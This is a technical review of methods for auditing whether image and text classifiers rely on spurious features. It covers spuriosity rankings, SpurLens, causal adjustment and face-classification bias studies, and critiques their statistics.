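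The evidence for the method comes from cases where the effect should be about zero. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured the effect of "starts with a vowel" on a reward model. As they added more typos, comparing originals with single rewrites made starting with a vowel look increasingly harmful, because rewriting removed the typos. The round-trip estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier while making long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. Both estimates were small, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. The typo test is close to the most favourable case for the correction, since GPT-4o fixes typos in nearly every rewrite, whichever attribute it is changing.

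All of these experiments used text. The nearest result for images is the 2019 comparison of autoencoder estimates. In that comparison, using two generated images worked better on coloured bars but not consistently on scenes, and the method didn't send an image through the editor twice. A direct test could use rendered images with a known effect, such as the bars or the simulated brain scans. The auditor would edit each image, then edit it back, and compare the estimates from one edit and from two with the true value.

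## Audits that rely on features already present in photographs

An auditor who doesn't trust any image-editing tool can use unedited photographs. A large collection usually contains many pictures of the same kind of object, some with a given feature and some without it. The auditor sorts the pictures by how strongly they show the feature, then compares the model's accuracy on the two ends of the list. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) report that Meta's vision-language model Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse.

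Every picture in this comparison contains a fire hydrant, so an unequal mix of labels can't inflate the gap as it did with the coloured bars. But hydrants on streets may be larger, closer to the camera or less hidden than hydrants in warehouses, and the 13-point gap includes the effect of any such difference.

### Sorting with a network's own detectors

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, developed this design for ImageNet classifiers. They wanted to find features that nobody had listed in advance, so they used the internal units of a neural network as detectors. They chose a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on images altered to mislead it, because the units of such networks are easier to interpret. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they selected the five units that contributed most to the class's score. People then labelled each unit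 as core or spurious for that class after viewing the five images that activated it most, along with heat maps and versions of the images altered to exaggerate whatever the unit responds to.

Of the 5,000 class-unit pairs, 630 were labeled spurious, spread over 357 classes. The label depends on the class as well as the unit, so a unit that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

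The spuriosity of an image x is the average activation of the spurious units, after putting them on a common scale:

spuriosity(x) = (1 / |S|) · Σ_{i in S} (r_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i

Here S is the set of units labelled spurious for the class, r_i(x) is how strongly x activates unit i, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class. Wang and colleagues ranked the validation images of each class by this number. They subtracted a model's accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked images from its accuracy on the ten highest-ranked. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30%.

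With an accuracy of about 80%, the average gap over 357 classes has a standard error of about one percentage point, but the gap for a single class, with ten images at each end, has a standard error of about 18 points. This matters for another of their findings, that the classes with large gaps tended to be the same from model to model (the average correlation was 0.69). Wang and colleagues concluded that bias depends far more on the training data than on the training method. But they tested every model on the same twenty images per class. If the ten low-ranked images of a class happen to be difficult, all the models will show a large gap for it, whether or not they share a spurious cue.

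In 15.7% of the classes, the models did worse when the spurious feature was strongly present. For "car wheel", the spurious feature was the metal body of the car, and accuracy was on average 54.2% lower on images where it was strongly present. A picture that shows a lot of the body often shows a whole car, which belongs to a different class. Wang and colleagues checked the five classes with the most negative gaps against a more careful set of labels. Of the images in the top tenth for spuriosity, 80% contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% in the bottom tenth. Some of the models' "errors" on these images are therefore reasonable answers. A negative gap doesn't mean that the models ignore the car body, and may even mean that they rely on it.

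Wang and colleagues also used the rankings to retrain classifiers. They adjusted only the final layer, using the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each class, and stopped once the accuracy gap fell below 5%. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3%. Adjusting the layer on random images did not close the gap. The result is useful if the aim is similar accuracy on both kinds of image. It doesn't show that the classifier stopped using the feature, because the gap combines the feature's effect with the effects of every other difference between images at the two ends of the ranking, and these effects can cancel out.

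### Proposing cues with a language model

The rankings depend on human labelling, and they revealed no spurious feature in nearly two thirds of ImageNet's classes. SpurLens replaces the labelling with a language model and an object detector, and tests vision-language models instead of classifiers.

For each target object, GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear in pictures of it. The pipeline then asks GPT-4 further questions to remove candidates that are part of the target, that nearly always accompany it, or that a detector would struggle to find, such as sunlight. OWLv2, a detector that can search for any object by name, looks for each remaining candidate in every picture. For each candidate, the pipeline sorts the pictures by OWLv2's highest confidence score in each one.

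The pipeline then runs the model on the K pictures with the highest scores and the K with the lowest. K is 100 for COCO and 50 for the two sets from ImageNet. Three differently worded questions ask whether the target is in the picture, and the model must answer yes or no. If the target is in every picture, the share of "yes" answers is the perception accuracy (PA). If it is in none of them, the share is the hallucination rate (HR). The two gaps are

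PA gap = P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue)

HR gap = P(yes | no object, cue) − P(yes | no object, no cue)

For each class, SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap. Hosseini and colleagues then average these largest gaps over the classes.

GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of COCO objects when the selected cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent, a gap of 20.4 points. Its hallucination rate on 100 ImageNet classes was 5.2% with the cue and 0.2% without it, the basis for the paper's claim of a 26-fold increase. On COCO, the rates were 11.2% and 1.4%, an eightfold increase. The multiple is larger on ImageNet only because the rate without the cue is lower there. In percentage points, the increase was 5.1 on ImageNet and 9.8 on COCO. The ImageNet multiple is also sensitive to rounding, since a rate reported as 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%.

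The newest model in the main comparison, Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026, also has gaps. Its accuracy fell from 96.9% to 86.4% on COCO and from 97.0% to 83.3% on the ImageNet classes. The summary gives its hallucination rates as 18.8% and 1.9% for ImageNet and 6.8% and 0.3% for COCO, but its class-by-class gaps for COCO average about 16.5 points, so the summary has probably swapped the two datasets. GPT-5 appears only in the results for HardImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues. Its accuracy on gymnastic horizontal bars was 22.7 points higher in pictures with a foam pit.

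Hosseini and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. The selected cue may differ between models, so a larger gap may reflect a different cue.

The yes-or-no format doesn't seem to cause the hallucinations. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL for detailed descriptions of COCO pictures that lacked the target, it mentioned the target for 8.8% of the pictures with the cue and 1.4% of those without it.

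For 20 COCO classes and 25 ImageNet classes, people judged whether the cue was present in the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked pictures. They agreed with the detector, OWLv2, in 92.5% of cases for COCO and 89.4% for ImageNet. Most disagreements were over high-ranked pictures that lacked the cue. Random errors of this kind would make the gap smaller. Hosseini and colleagues also recalculated the gap from human labels for 20 object-cue pairs, and the results had a correlation of 0.988 with the original gaps. These checks show that the pipeline sorts pictures well by the cue, but not that the cue causes the gap, because relabelling the same photographs leaves all their other differences in place.

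### How choosing the largest gap inflates it

Every measured gap is partly due to chance, because one end of the list may happen to contain more difficult pictures. If an auditor measures many cues and reports the largest gap, that gap will tend to be inflated by chance.

Suppose that a model recognises 80% of the objects in a class and that none of 16 candidate cues makes any difference. With 100 pictures at each end, the standard error of each cue's gap is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 5.7 percentage points. The largest of 16 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.77 standard errors above zero, so the cue with the largest measured gap would show a gap of about 10 points on average, purely by chance.

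Hosseini and colleagues measured this inflation with a random baseline. They shuffled each class's pictures 16 times, calculated the accuracy gap each time and kept the largest. They repeated this procedure 16 times and averaged the results. The table gives the SpurLens gap in percentage points, with the random baseline in brackets.

| Model | COCO | 100 ImageNet classes | HardImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
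| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.2 (8.7) | 6.7 (5.0) | 5.9 (5.3) |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 14.8 (8.6) | 17.7 (9.4) | 15.0 (8.5) |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 16.0 (8.4) | 15.7 (8.4) | 13.2 (7.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 (10.6) | 11.9 (8.3) | 12.6 (9.1) |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 10.5 (not run) | 13.8 (not run) | 9.7 (not run) |

Every SpurLens gap that has a random baseline exceeds it, which is good evidence that chance alone doesn't produce these gaps. But the baseline is large. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, random orderings give a gap more than half as large as the reported one.

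The baseline also gives a rough lower limit for the true gap. The error in the winning gap can't be larger than the largest error among all the candidates, which averages about 10.6 points for 16 candidates. The winning cues for GPT-4o-mini on COCO therefore have a true average gap of at least about 20.4 − 10.6 = 9.8 points. The true figure could be close to 20 if one cue in each class has a large enough lead to win regardless of error. If all 32 cues passed the filters, the largest error would average about 12.4 points and the limit would fall to 8.0. Related cues, such as "road" and "pavement", rank pictures similarly, so they provide fewer than two separate chances of a large error. For Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet, the limit is only 0.6 points.

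Hosseini and colleagues also compared SpurLens with the original human-assisted ranking of HardImageNet. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was 6.3 points with the original ranking and 12.6 with SpurLens, and they take the larger gaps as evidence that SpurLens is more effective. The comparison isn't fair, because SpurLens selects the largest of several gaps for each class, while the original ranking has only one. Even selecting the largest gap from 16 random orderings gives 9.1 points, more than the original ranking.

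The reported gaps shrink as K grows and level off at about 60. Hosseini and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the pictures becoming less extreme, but selection may also explain part of it. A larger K reduces the chance errors, so selection inflates the gaps less.

The random baseline covered accuracy but not hallucination. GPT-4o-mini reported absent objects in 0.3% of randomly chosen ImageNet pictures. By a rough calculation from that rate, with 50 pictures at each end, the largest gap among 16 random orderings would be about 2 percentage points. The measured gap was 5.1 points, so selection probably accounts for some of it but not all. The 26-fold ratio is less reliable, because selecting for a large gap favours cues whose low end happens to have no hallucinations.

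An audit can avoid overstating the gap of the cue it selects by choosing the cue on one half of the pictures and measuring its gap on the other half. Chance errors in the second half didn't affect the choice, so they don't favour the chosen cue. Choosing the cue with one model and measuring its gap with another on the same pictures is less effective, because a picture that is difficult for one model tends to be difficult for another.

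*CounterAnimal* (2024), a test set for CLIP models, contains photographs of animals on common and uncommon backgrounds. Its builders chose pairs of backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed greatly, so the drop for that model is partly a result of the selection. This also puts CLIP models at a disadvantage when they are compared with ImageNet classifiers, whose errors were not used to select the pictures.

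### When the two ends differ in other ways

New pictures would remove the selection effect but not the confounding. The largest gap for GPT-4o-mini on COCO was for keyboards, which it recognised 67.2 points more often in pictures with a wrist rest. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but a picture in which a detector can find a wrist rest is probably a close view of a desk, where the keyboard is large too. In a picture of a whole office, the keyboard may be only a few pixels high, so the model may miss it.

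Hosseini and colleagues tried to close the gaps with better prompts. In one test, the prompt named the cue not to rely on, and Qwen2-VL's accuracy gap on HardImageNet rose from 6.2 to 8.1 points. They conclude that the bias is too fundamental for prompting to fix. The result is also consistent with a gap caused by small or hidden objects, which a prompt can't make easier to see.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that the surroundings matter. A vision-language model divides a picture into small patches before processing it. The team deleted the patches that contained the target object and asked the model whether the object was there. Qwen2-VL answered yes for 35.3% of COCO pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. The team had removed the object from both groups, so its visibility can't explain the difference. The model might still use the position and shape of the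 missing region, which could differ between the groups.

### Adjusting for the differences

Auditors can use statistics to correct for a difference they have measured. For example, COCO includes outlines of its objects, so an auditor could compare pictures in which the keyboards are about the same size. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, by Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, uses the same method to correct for several factors at once, though its factors are imaging conditions such as blur, noise and contrast rather than objects.

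The auditor begins with a graph whose arrows show which factors influence which others. In dim light, for instance, a photographer may use a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects, and a higher sensor sensitivity, which adds noise. Blurred pictures will then also tend to be noisy, and a plain comparison of sharp and blurred pictures would mix the two effects. The graph identifies the factors W that the auditor must hold fixed to isolate the effect of a factor V. The estimate of changing V from v to v′ is

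effect = (1/n) · Σ_j [m(w_j, v′) − m(w_j, v)]

Here n is the number of pictures, w_j is the value of W for picture j, and m(w, v) is the expected accuracy on pictures with those values. Drenkow and colleagues estimate m with a random forest, a prediction model trained on which pictures the classifier got right and wrong. For each picture, the forest predicts the accuracy with v′ and with v, keeping W the same, and the audit averages the differences. This is the backdoor adjustment that Goyal and colleagues described, except that it uses a prediction model instead of separate averages for each combination of factors.

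The formula makes the strong assumption that, among pictures with the same W, those with v and those with v′ don't differ in anything else that affects accuracy. An unmeasured factor that influences both V and accuracy would bias the estimate, and adding more pictures wouldn't remove the bias. The data must also contain both values of V for each value of W. If wrist rests appeared only in close views, the estimate would depend on how the forest extrapolates to distant keyboards with wrist rests.

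To test the method, Drenkow and colleagues randomly generated ten graphs, each linking five kinds of image distortion. They applied the distortions to ImageNet pictures in the combinations each graph produced, and estimated each distortion's effect from the resulting 50,000 pictures. Because they controlled the process, they could also set one distortion by hand, generate new pictures and measure the true effect. The estimates were off by an average of 0.91, 0.76 and 0.79 percentage points for the three classifiers. The average true effect was a loss of about 5 points, so the errors are small but not negligible.

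They then gave the method wrong graphs. Adding up to four false arrows increased the average error by at most 0.04 points, probably because adjusting for an unnecessary factor usually does little harm. Deleting four arrows increased it by 0.38 to 0.44 points. These results are reassuring about mistakes in the arrows, but all five distortions remained in the data throughout, so the test never hid a factor. Hidden factors are the main danger in real photographs because nobody can list everything that differs between pictures of keyboards with and without wrist rests, whereas camera engineers can list most of what affects exposure.

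The experiment used simulated conditions because public photo collections usually lack the camera settings that the method needs. Impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.1 points when it was the only distortion, but by 7.0 and 12.4 points in two simulated settings that also included other distortions. Edited pairs that add a feature to clean pictures may therefore give a poor estimate of its effect in the pictures a model is used on.

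### Testing for dependence within a label

A simpler kind of adjustment holds only the correct label fixed. Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, used it on networks that decide from drone pictures whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. For each feature, they tested the hypothesis

X ⊥ Ŷ | Y

where X is the feature, Ŷ is the network's prediction and Y is the correct label. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The hypothesis is that, among plants with the same correct label, the prediction doesn't vary with the feature. If the data contradict it, the audit concludes that the network uses information contained in the feature.

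Holding the label fixed gives the right answer in Goyal and colleagues' example of cars and bicycles. Among pictures that all contain bicycles, the model's score doesn't depend on whether a car is also present, so the test should find that the model doesn't use cars.

No test of conditional independence works for every kind of data, so Penzel and colleagues used three. One estimates how much information the feature and the prediction share once the label is known. The other two use kernels, functions that measure how similar two values are, and can detect nonlinear relationships.

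The tests covered eight features and used 194 test pictures. A network trained only on ImageNet showed no dependence on any of the features, as expected, since it had never learned the task. The network trained on cauliflowers depended on the diameter of the head, which farmers go by, even though leaves usually hide it. It also depended on the picture's brightness and recording date. An adjusted version, which swapped the predictions that seemed unreliable, still depended on brightness but no longer on the date. Neither version showed dependence on weeds, plant diameter or position in the field. With only 194 pictures, the tests could easily miss a weak dependence.

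The result for the date does not establish that the network uses a spurious cue. The network's only input is the picture, so the date can affect its score only through visible features that change over time. One is the weather, which would be a spurious cue. Another is growth, because plants in later pictures have had more time to develop. The label has only two values, and "ready" covers heads of many sizes. A network that relied only on head size could therefore give higher scores to later pictures within the "ready" group, and the test would then indicate that it uses the date. Holding both the label and the head diameter fixed would reduce this problem.

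The tests also don't measure the size of an effect. Penzel and colleagues also plotted the prediction against each feature, separately for each label, but point out that these plots aren't causal counterfactuals. Changing the brightness of the same picture would be an easy way to check one of their findings, but there is no similar edit for the date.

### What unedited photographs offer

The best reason to use this design is to study features like the date. The growth of a plant, the season and the weather each change many things in a picture together, and a generative editor would have to predict those changes. Existing photographs show the combinations that occur. Skin colour is a similar case. Wang and colleagues fitted a new final layer to their network for the portraits in CelebA and looked at the units that contributed most to "blond hair" and "brown hair". Some responded to faces instead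 of hair, and the people in the pictures that activated them most and least differed in race. Ranking the existing pictures suggested what to investigate without an edit to change race, which might have altered many facial features at once.

Real photographs also show a feature in its natural forms. For example, photographs of real notes in varied handwriting and sizes avoid the error introduced by substituting printed words. However, the photographs with notes may differ in other ways from those without.

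Editing can also produce pictures unlike those a model usually sees. In ordinary COCO pictures without the target or the cue, Qwen2-VL reported the target 1.8% of the time. When Hosseini and colleagues deleted the target's patches from pictures that had contained it, the rate without the cue was 15.1%. Part of the increase is natural, because the target belongs in these scenes. Hosseini and colleagues think the unfamiliarity of the edited pictures also contributes, and that part would be an artefact of the editing.

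These audits work only if the collection contains enough suitable pictures. For every object, SpurLens needs at least K pictures with the cue and K without it. COCO has plenty of both for a common cue, such as a road next to a car. An auditor who wants to know how an elephant in a living room affects a detector would probably have to paste the elephant into a picture.

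## Studies that apply both approaches to the same models

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three commercial programs that label faces as male or female. They used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues tested whether dark skin itself caused such errors. They ran two classifiers both on such portraits and on synthetic faces whose skin tone they could change.

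Both classifiers were ResNet-50s, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced. On the team's own copy of the parliament portraits, both did significantly worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial programs had.

### Grids of synthetic faces

The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face. To learn which changes to the numbers alter which attribute, the team generated 5,000 faces, paid people to rate them, and fitted linear models that predict the ratings from the numbers. Each model gives a direction v along which its attribute changes. The team could then make a face as

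face = G(z₀ + a·v_skin + b·v_hair + c·v_gender)

Here G is the generator, z₀ is a starting point where all three attributes are neutral, and a, b and c are the sizes of the steps. Two values for each step give a grid of eight faces, one for each combination of pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Balakrishnan and colleagues made 1,000 of these grids, which they call transects.

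At first, shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine. The team therefore adjusted each direction so that moving along it did not change the linear models' predictions for the other attributes. This removed the visible change in gender, but the adjustment can only correct for attributes that people have rated.

People also labeled the finished grids. Five people rated each face on each of eight attributes, including how fake it looked, and the team counted a classifier's answer as an error when it disagreed with the gender the raters saw. The team used human labels because a synthetic face has no true gender or age, only an apparent one, and because the generator didn't always produce what the team had asked for. In one grid, raters saw a man where the settings called for a woman. Using another classifier to label the faces would have brought that classifier's biases into the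 test.

The team also used the ratings to filter the test images. It removed faces that looked fake or whose gender, skin tone or hair length was intermediate, which cut the set from 8,000 images to 5,713. Because the portraits show only adults, the team then removed children and teenagers, leaving 5,335 images.

On average, 5.3 of the eight faces in a grid remained, so many faces had lost some of their matched counterparts. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared error rates between groups of faces rather than subtracting scores within each grid. Their result is therefore closer to an observational audit of an unusually well-balanced collection than to a paired effect. Dropping faces of ambiguous gender may also have made the test easier, since a classifier is likely to get those wrong.

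### What the two audits found

On the portraits, the errors pointed to gender and skin tone. On the synthetic faces, both classifiers again made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on women with longer hair. But changing the skin tone made no consistent difference. To separate the attributes, the team fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of an error = β₀ + Σ βⱼ·xⱼ

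Each xⱼ records whether a face has a given attribute, such as dark skin or a beard, and βⱼ is the change in log-odds associated with that attribute when the other recorded attributes stay the same. Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and makeup had significant effects, while skin tone had a negligible effect.

The two audits suggest different ways to repair the classifiers. Results from the portraits suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while results from the synthetic faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as more children and teenagers.

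### How much of the gap hair length explains

Balakrishnan and colleagues think the two audits give different results mainly because of hair length. In the portraits, few men have long hair, and short hair is common among dark-skinned women but very rare among light-skinned women. A classifier that treats short hair as a sign of a man will make many of its errors on dark-skinned women, even if it doesn't use skin tone. Correcting for hair length within the portraits is difficult because so few of the light-skinned women have short hair.

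An earlier study suggests that hair is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested IBM's Watson gender classifier on 1,204 portraits from the same six countries. Most of the dark-skinned women it labelled as men had short hair, so the team sorted all the women by hair length.

| Women in the portraits | Share with short hair | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair |
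|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned | 72% | 75% | 92% |
| Light-skinned | 46% | 90% | 99.5% |

Accuracy is lower for women with short hair in both groups, but it is also lower for dark-skinned women at either hair length. Weighting each group's accuracies by its shares of short and long hair gives a gap of about 15 percentage points between the groups. If only 46% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, their accuracy would rise from about 80% to 0.46 × 75 + 0.54 × 92 = 84%. The difference in hair length therefore explains about 4 of the 15 points. This is a rough estimate, because the study's overall accuracies (82.5% and 98.5%) don't quite match its figures by hair length.

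The true share could be larger. Muthukumar and colleagues classed 46% of the light-skinned women as short-haired, while Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost none, so the two teams must have used different cutoffs for short hair. If "short" often means chin-length hair in one skin-tone group and cropped hair in the other, a comparison among short-haired women still mixes the effects of hair and skin tone.

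Muthukumar and colleagues also tested classifiers on portraits cropped so tightly that no hair was visible, and the gap remained. One of these classifiers was correct for 66.3% of dark-skinned women and 80.6% of light-skinned women. This shows that a gap can arise without visible hair, but not that hair has no effect on Watson or the two ResNet-50 networks when it is visible.

### Changing the skin tone in real portraits

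The synthetic faces have a flaw that could hide an effect of skin tone. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed, after collecting the ratings, that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. A classifier that associates earrings with women would then be unusually accurate on dark-skinned women. The raters hadn't recorded earrings, so the regression couldn't correct for them.

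The generator also often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long hair didn't increase the errors on men. The raters recorded beards, but the regression treats the effects of the attributes as additive. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the effects of skin tone and hair length were not additive, so a skin-tone coefficient near zero could be an average of effects that differ by hair length.

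Editing a real portrait avoids the earrings problem because only the skin colour changes. Muthukumar and colleagues found that light and dark skin in the portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, not hue, so they changed the brightness in two ways. One method adds a constant to the brightness, which is fast but often looks unnatural. The other, called optimal transport, gives the skin the whole range of brightness found in another person's skin while changing the picture as little as possible. The results look more realistic, but the method was so slow that the team used only ten target skin tones.

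The researchers lightened the skin in images of dark-skinned women and darkened it in images of light-skinned women, then compared Watson's score for "male" before and after. For each face, they averaged the new scores over all its edited versions.

| Edit | 95% interval for the average change | Faces whose score changed by at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women lightened, constant shift | −0.013 to 0.015 | 86.6% |
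| Dark-skinned women lightened, optimal transport | −0.071 to −0.003 | 76.6% |
| Light-skinned women darkened, constant shift | −0.010 to 0.001 | 96.3% |
| Light-skinned women darkened, optimal transport | −0.035 to 0.016 | 92.1% |

Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. This fairly describes the averages, but the more realistic edit of the dark-skinned women did produce a change distinguishable from zero. That edit, which lightened their skin, also changed Watson's classifications of 9 of the 212 women from wrong to right. The researchers call this very few, but Watson had misclassified only about 35 of these women, so the edit corrected about a quarter of its errors. Nine women are 4.2% of the group, compared with an accuracy gap of 16 points between dark-skinned and light-skinned women. The net gain would be smaller if lightening also turned some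 right answers wrong.

Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that skin tone is the main cause of the gap. They used different classifiers and editing methods, and the earrings can't have affected the real portraits. The experiments don't rule out a small effect of skin tone.

They also leave much of the gap unexplained. The dark-skinned women in the portraits are mostly of African descent, and may differ from the light-skinned women in facial structure and makeup as well as hair. Changing the brightness of the skin doesn't change the shape of the face. Muthukumar and colleagues suspect the lips, eyes and cheeks, because these stood out when they searched for the smallest part of a picture that another classifier would still label "female". The regression on synthetic faces also points to makeup. But the search didn't change the lips or cheeks while keeping the rest of the face the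 same, so it suggests a cause without measuring its effect.

### Who bears the errors

Whatever the cause, Watson misclassified 17.5% of the dark-skinned women in the portraits and 1.5% of the light-skinned ones. A dark-skinned woman whom a program labels as a man is still harmed if the program was responding to her hair. The unequal error rates are therefore the relevant result for deciding whether to use the program on people like those in the portraits, and correcting them for hair length would hide the harm.

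Balakrishnan and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that observational audits give useful information about unequal impact within the population tested, but warn against applying the results to other populations. For example, middle-aged Scandinavian and African politicians don't represent the people of the United States. The synthetic faces don't represent any population either, because the team deliberately made unusual combinations of attributes common.

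They suggest combining the effects of the separate attributes with how often those attributes occur in a population to predict whom the errors will affect there. The portraits would be a good test. If the effects measured on synthetic faces are correct and complete, they should reproduce the high error rate for dark-skinned women after accounting for the hair, age and makeup of the people in the portraits. A large remaining gap would show that the grids had missed something, such as facial structure. The published comparison doesn't include this test, so the explanation based on hair is plausible but unconfirmed.

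### Later experiments on face recognition

Two members of the team later applied the method to face recognition, where a program decides whether two pictures show the same person. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) started from 100 synthetic faces and made six versions of each, one for every combination of sex (male or female) and racial appearance (White, Black or East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of every version, for a total of 10,200 images.

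There is no true answer to whether two synthetic faces belong to the same person, so nine people judged each of 48,000 pairs. The three research models tested had the lowest error rates on White faces and were less accurate on Black and East Asian ones. People's similarity judgments did not differ significantly between racial groups. This makes it less likely that the models did worse on some groups because the generator produced less varied faces for them, which would make different "people" harder to tell apart.

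This result doesn't contradict the finding on skin tone, because Liang and colleagues changed race as a whole, including the shape of the face, and studied a different task. Their method also has a weakness that the earlier study avoided. They used an existing classifier to label the race and gender of the 100,000 faces from which they learned the directions. If that classifier relied on hairstyle to recognise race, the generator would change hairstyle along with race.

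How a photograph is taken may affect face recognition as much as the person's skin colour does. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) is an observational study of how bright facial skin appears in photographs. Pairs in which the skin was unusually dark or bright produced more false matches than pairs of medium brightness, and pictures of African Americans were darker on average. The study suggests adjusting the lighting for each picture as it is taken. Brightness is easy to edit, so one could test whether it causes the extra false matches by changing the exposure of the same photographs and counting the false matches again.

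### Photographs that show only the spurious feature

The face studies compare errors between groups of people. For objects, an auditor can also collect photographs in which the spurious feature appears without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. If a classifier still labels such a photograph "hummingbird", the bird can't have caused the prediction.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, collected such photographs for ImageNet classes and also used an image generator to add some of the same features to other pictures. To find the features, they split a ResNet-50's score for each class into a sum of contributions:

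score for class k = α₁ + α₂ + … + constant

Each α belongs to a pattern that varies between the training images of that class. For each pattern, people looked at the images with the largest contributions and at an image that the network produced. They marked the pattern as spurious if these images mainly showed something other than the object. They found 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

For 100 of these features, the team collected 75 photographs each, mostly from a public collection of 9 million. Two people checked that every photograph showed the feature but not the object. The test set, Spurious ImageNet, has no hard edges or redrawn tissue because nobody edited the photographs. The team kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had assigned to the wrong class, so error rates on the set don't show how often a bird feeder causes a classifier to predict "hummingbird"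 in ordinary photographs.

The main measure is again an AUC, here the probability that a classifier gives a higher score for the class to an ordinary picture of the object than to a picture with only the spurious feature. A ConvNeXt-L network trained on standard ImageNet averaged 0.803 over the 100 classes, and one pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet averaged 0.910. The larger version has separate classes for some of the spurious features, such as flags, which may help a network distinguish them from the object.

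A model can have a high AUC and still make many errors, because AUC depends only on whether images with the object score higher than images without it. For "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, the second ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 but labelled more than 70% of the pictures without a quill as "quill".

In a smaller check, the team avoided the selection problem by collecting ten photographs for each of three features without using a classifier to filter them. The ResNet-50 gave the spurious answer for 6 of the 10 bird feeders ("hummingbird"), 8 of the 10 scenes with buildings and canals ("gondola") and 7 of the 10 American flags ("flagpole"). These are large effects, but the check covers only three features and one network, which the team had also used to find those features.

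Neuhaus and colleagues then removed the positive contributions of the spurious patterns from the network's score and ran it on the same 30 photographs. The errors fell from 6 to 3, from 8 to 4 and from 7 to 0. This paired comparison changes the model and keeps the pictures the same, so it has no edit artefacts. It confirms that these internal patterns contributed to the wrong answers, but a pattern may respond to more than one thing. The pattern for bird feeders, for example, also responds to red flowers.

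In the other part of the study, a diffusion editor added spurious features to existing pictures. Adding graffiti changed the ResNet-50's prediction to "freight car", a water jet changed it to "fireboat", a flag changed it to "flagpole" and a label changed it to "hard disc". None of the edits added a visible part of the predicted object.

The photographs and the edits agree on these examples, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because at every step the editor changed the picture to raise the target class's score on the same network that the team then tested. It gave this goal twice the weight of the spurious pattern. The result is therefore a counterfactual explanation, not a twin pair. The search was free to draw a freight car, so its success with graffiti alone is still informative. But the study shows only selected examples and doesn't report how many of the 322 features would pass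 such a test, or how much each changes the score on average.

### Screening on natural data and confirming with edits

Researchers can find candidate features in unedited data with little effort, then edit the data to test whether a model uses them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers and reports how many candidates passed each stage. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", writing each as a short program that returns true or false for any text.

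The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns from the 625 proposed left 172. Each was tested for an association with a particular label, the test was repeated on separate data, and the ten best were kept. On unedited examples, two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, favoured the associated label when any of the ten patterns was present, even where that label was wrong.

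For the paired test, GPT-4o rewrote texts to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label. The program verified that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked the meaning. A pattern counted as confirmed if removing it significantly lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label.

| Task | Classifier | Patterns tested with edits | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
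| Relation between two sentences | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Relation between two sentences | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Toxic comments | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Film reviews, SST-2 | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| Film reviews, IMDB | BERT | 8 | 0 |

For sentence pairs, screening identified the same ten patterns for both classifiers. Only the edits in the second stage revealed that BERT relied on three patterns that did not affect RoBERTa.

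A pattern that fails the test may still affect a classifier. One such pattern combined a word such as "always" in one sentence with a word such as "never" in the other. It had the strongest association with its label but failed on both classifiers, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that classifiers don't necessarily use the patterns associated with a label. Yet removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed on BERT. It occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm a real effect.

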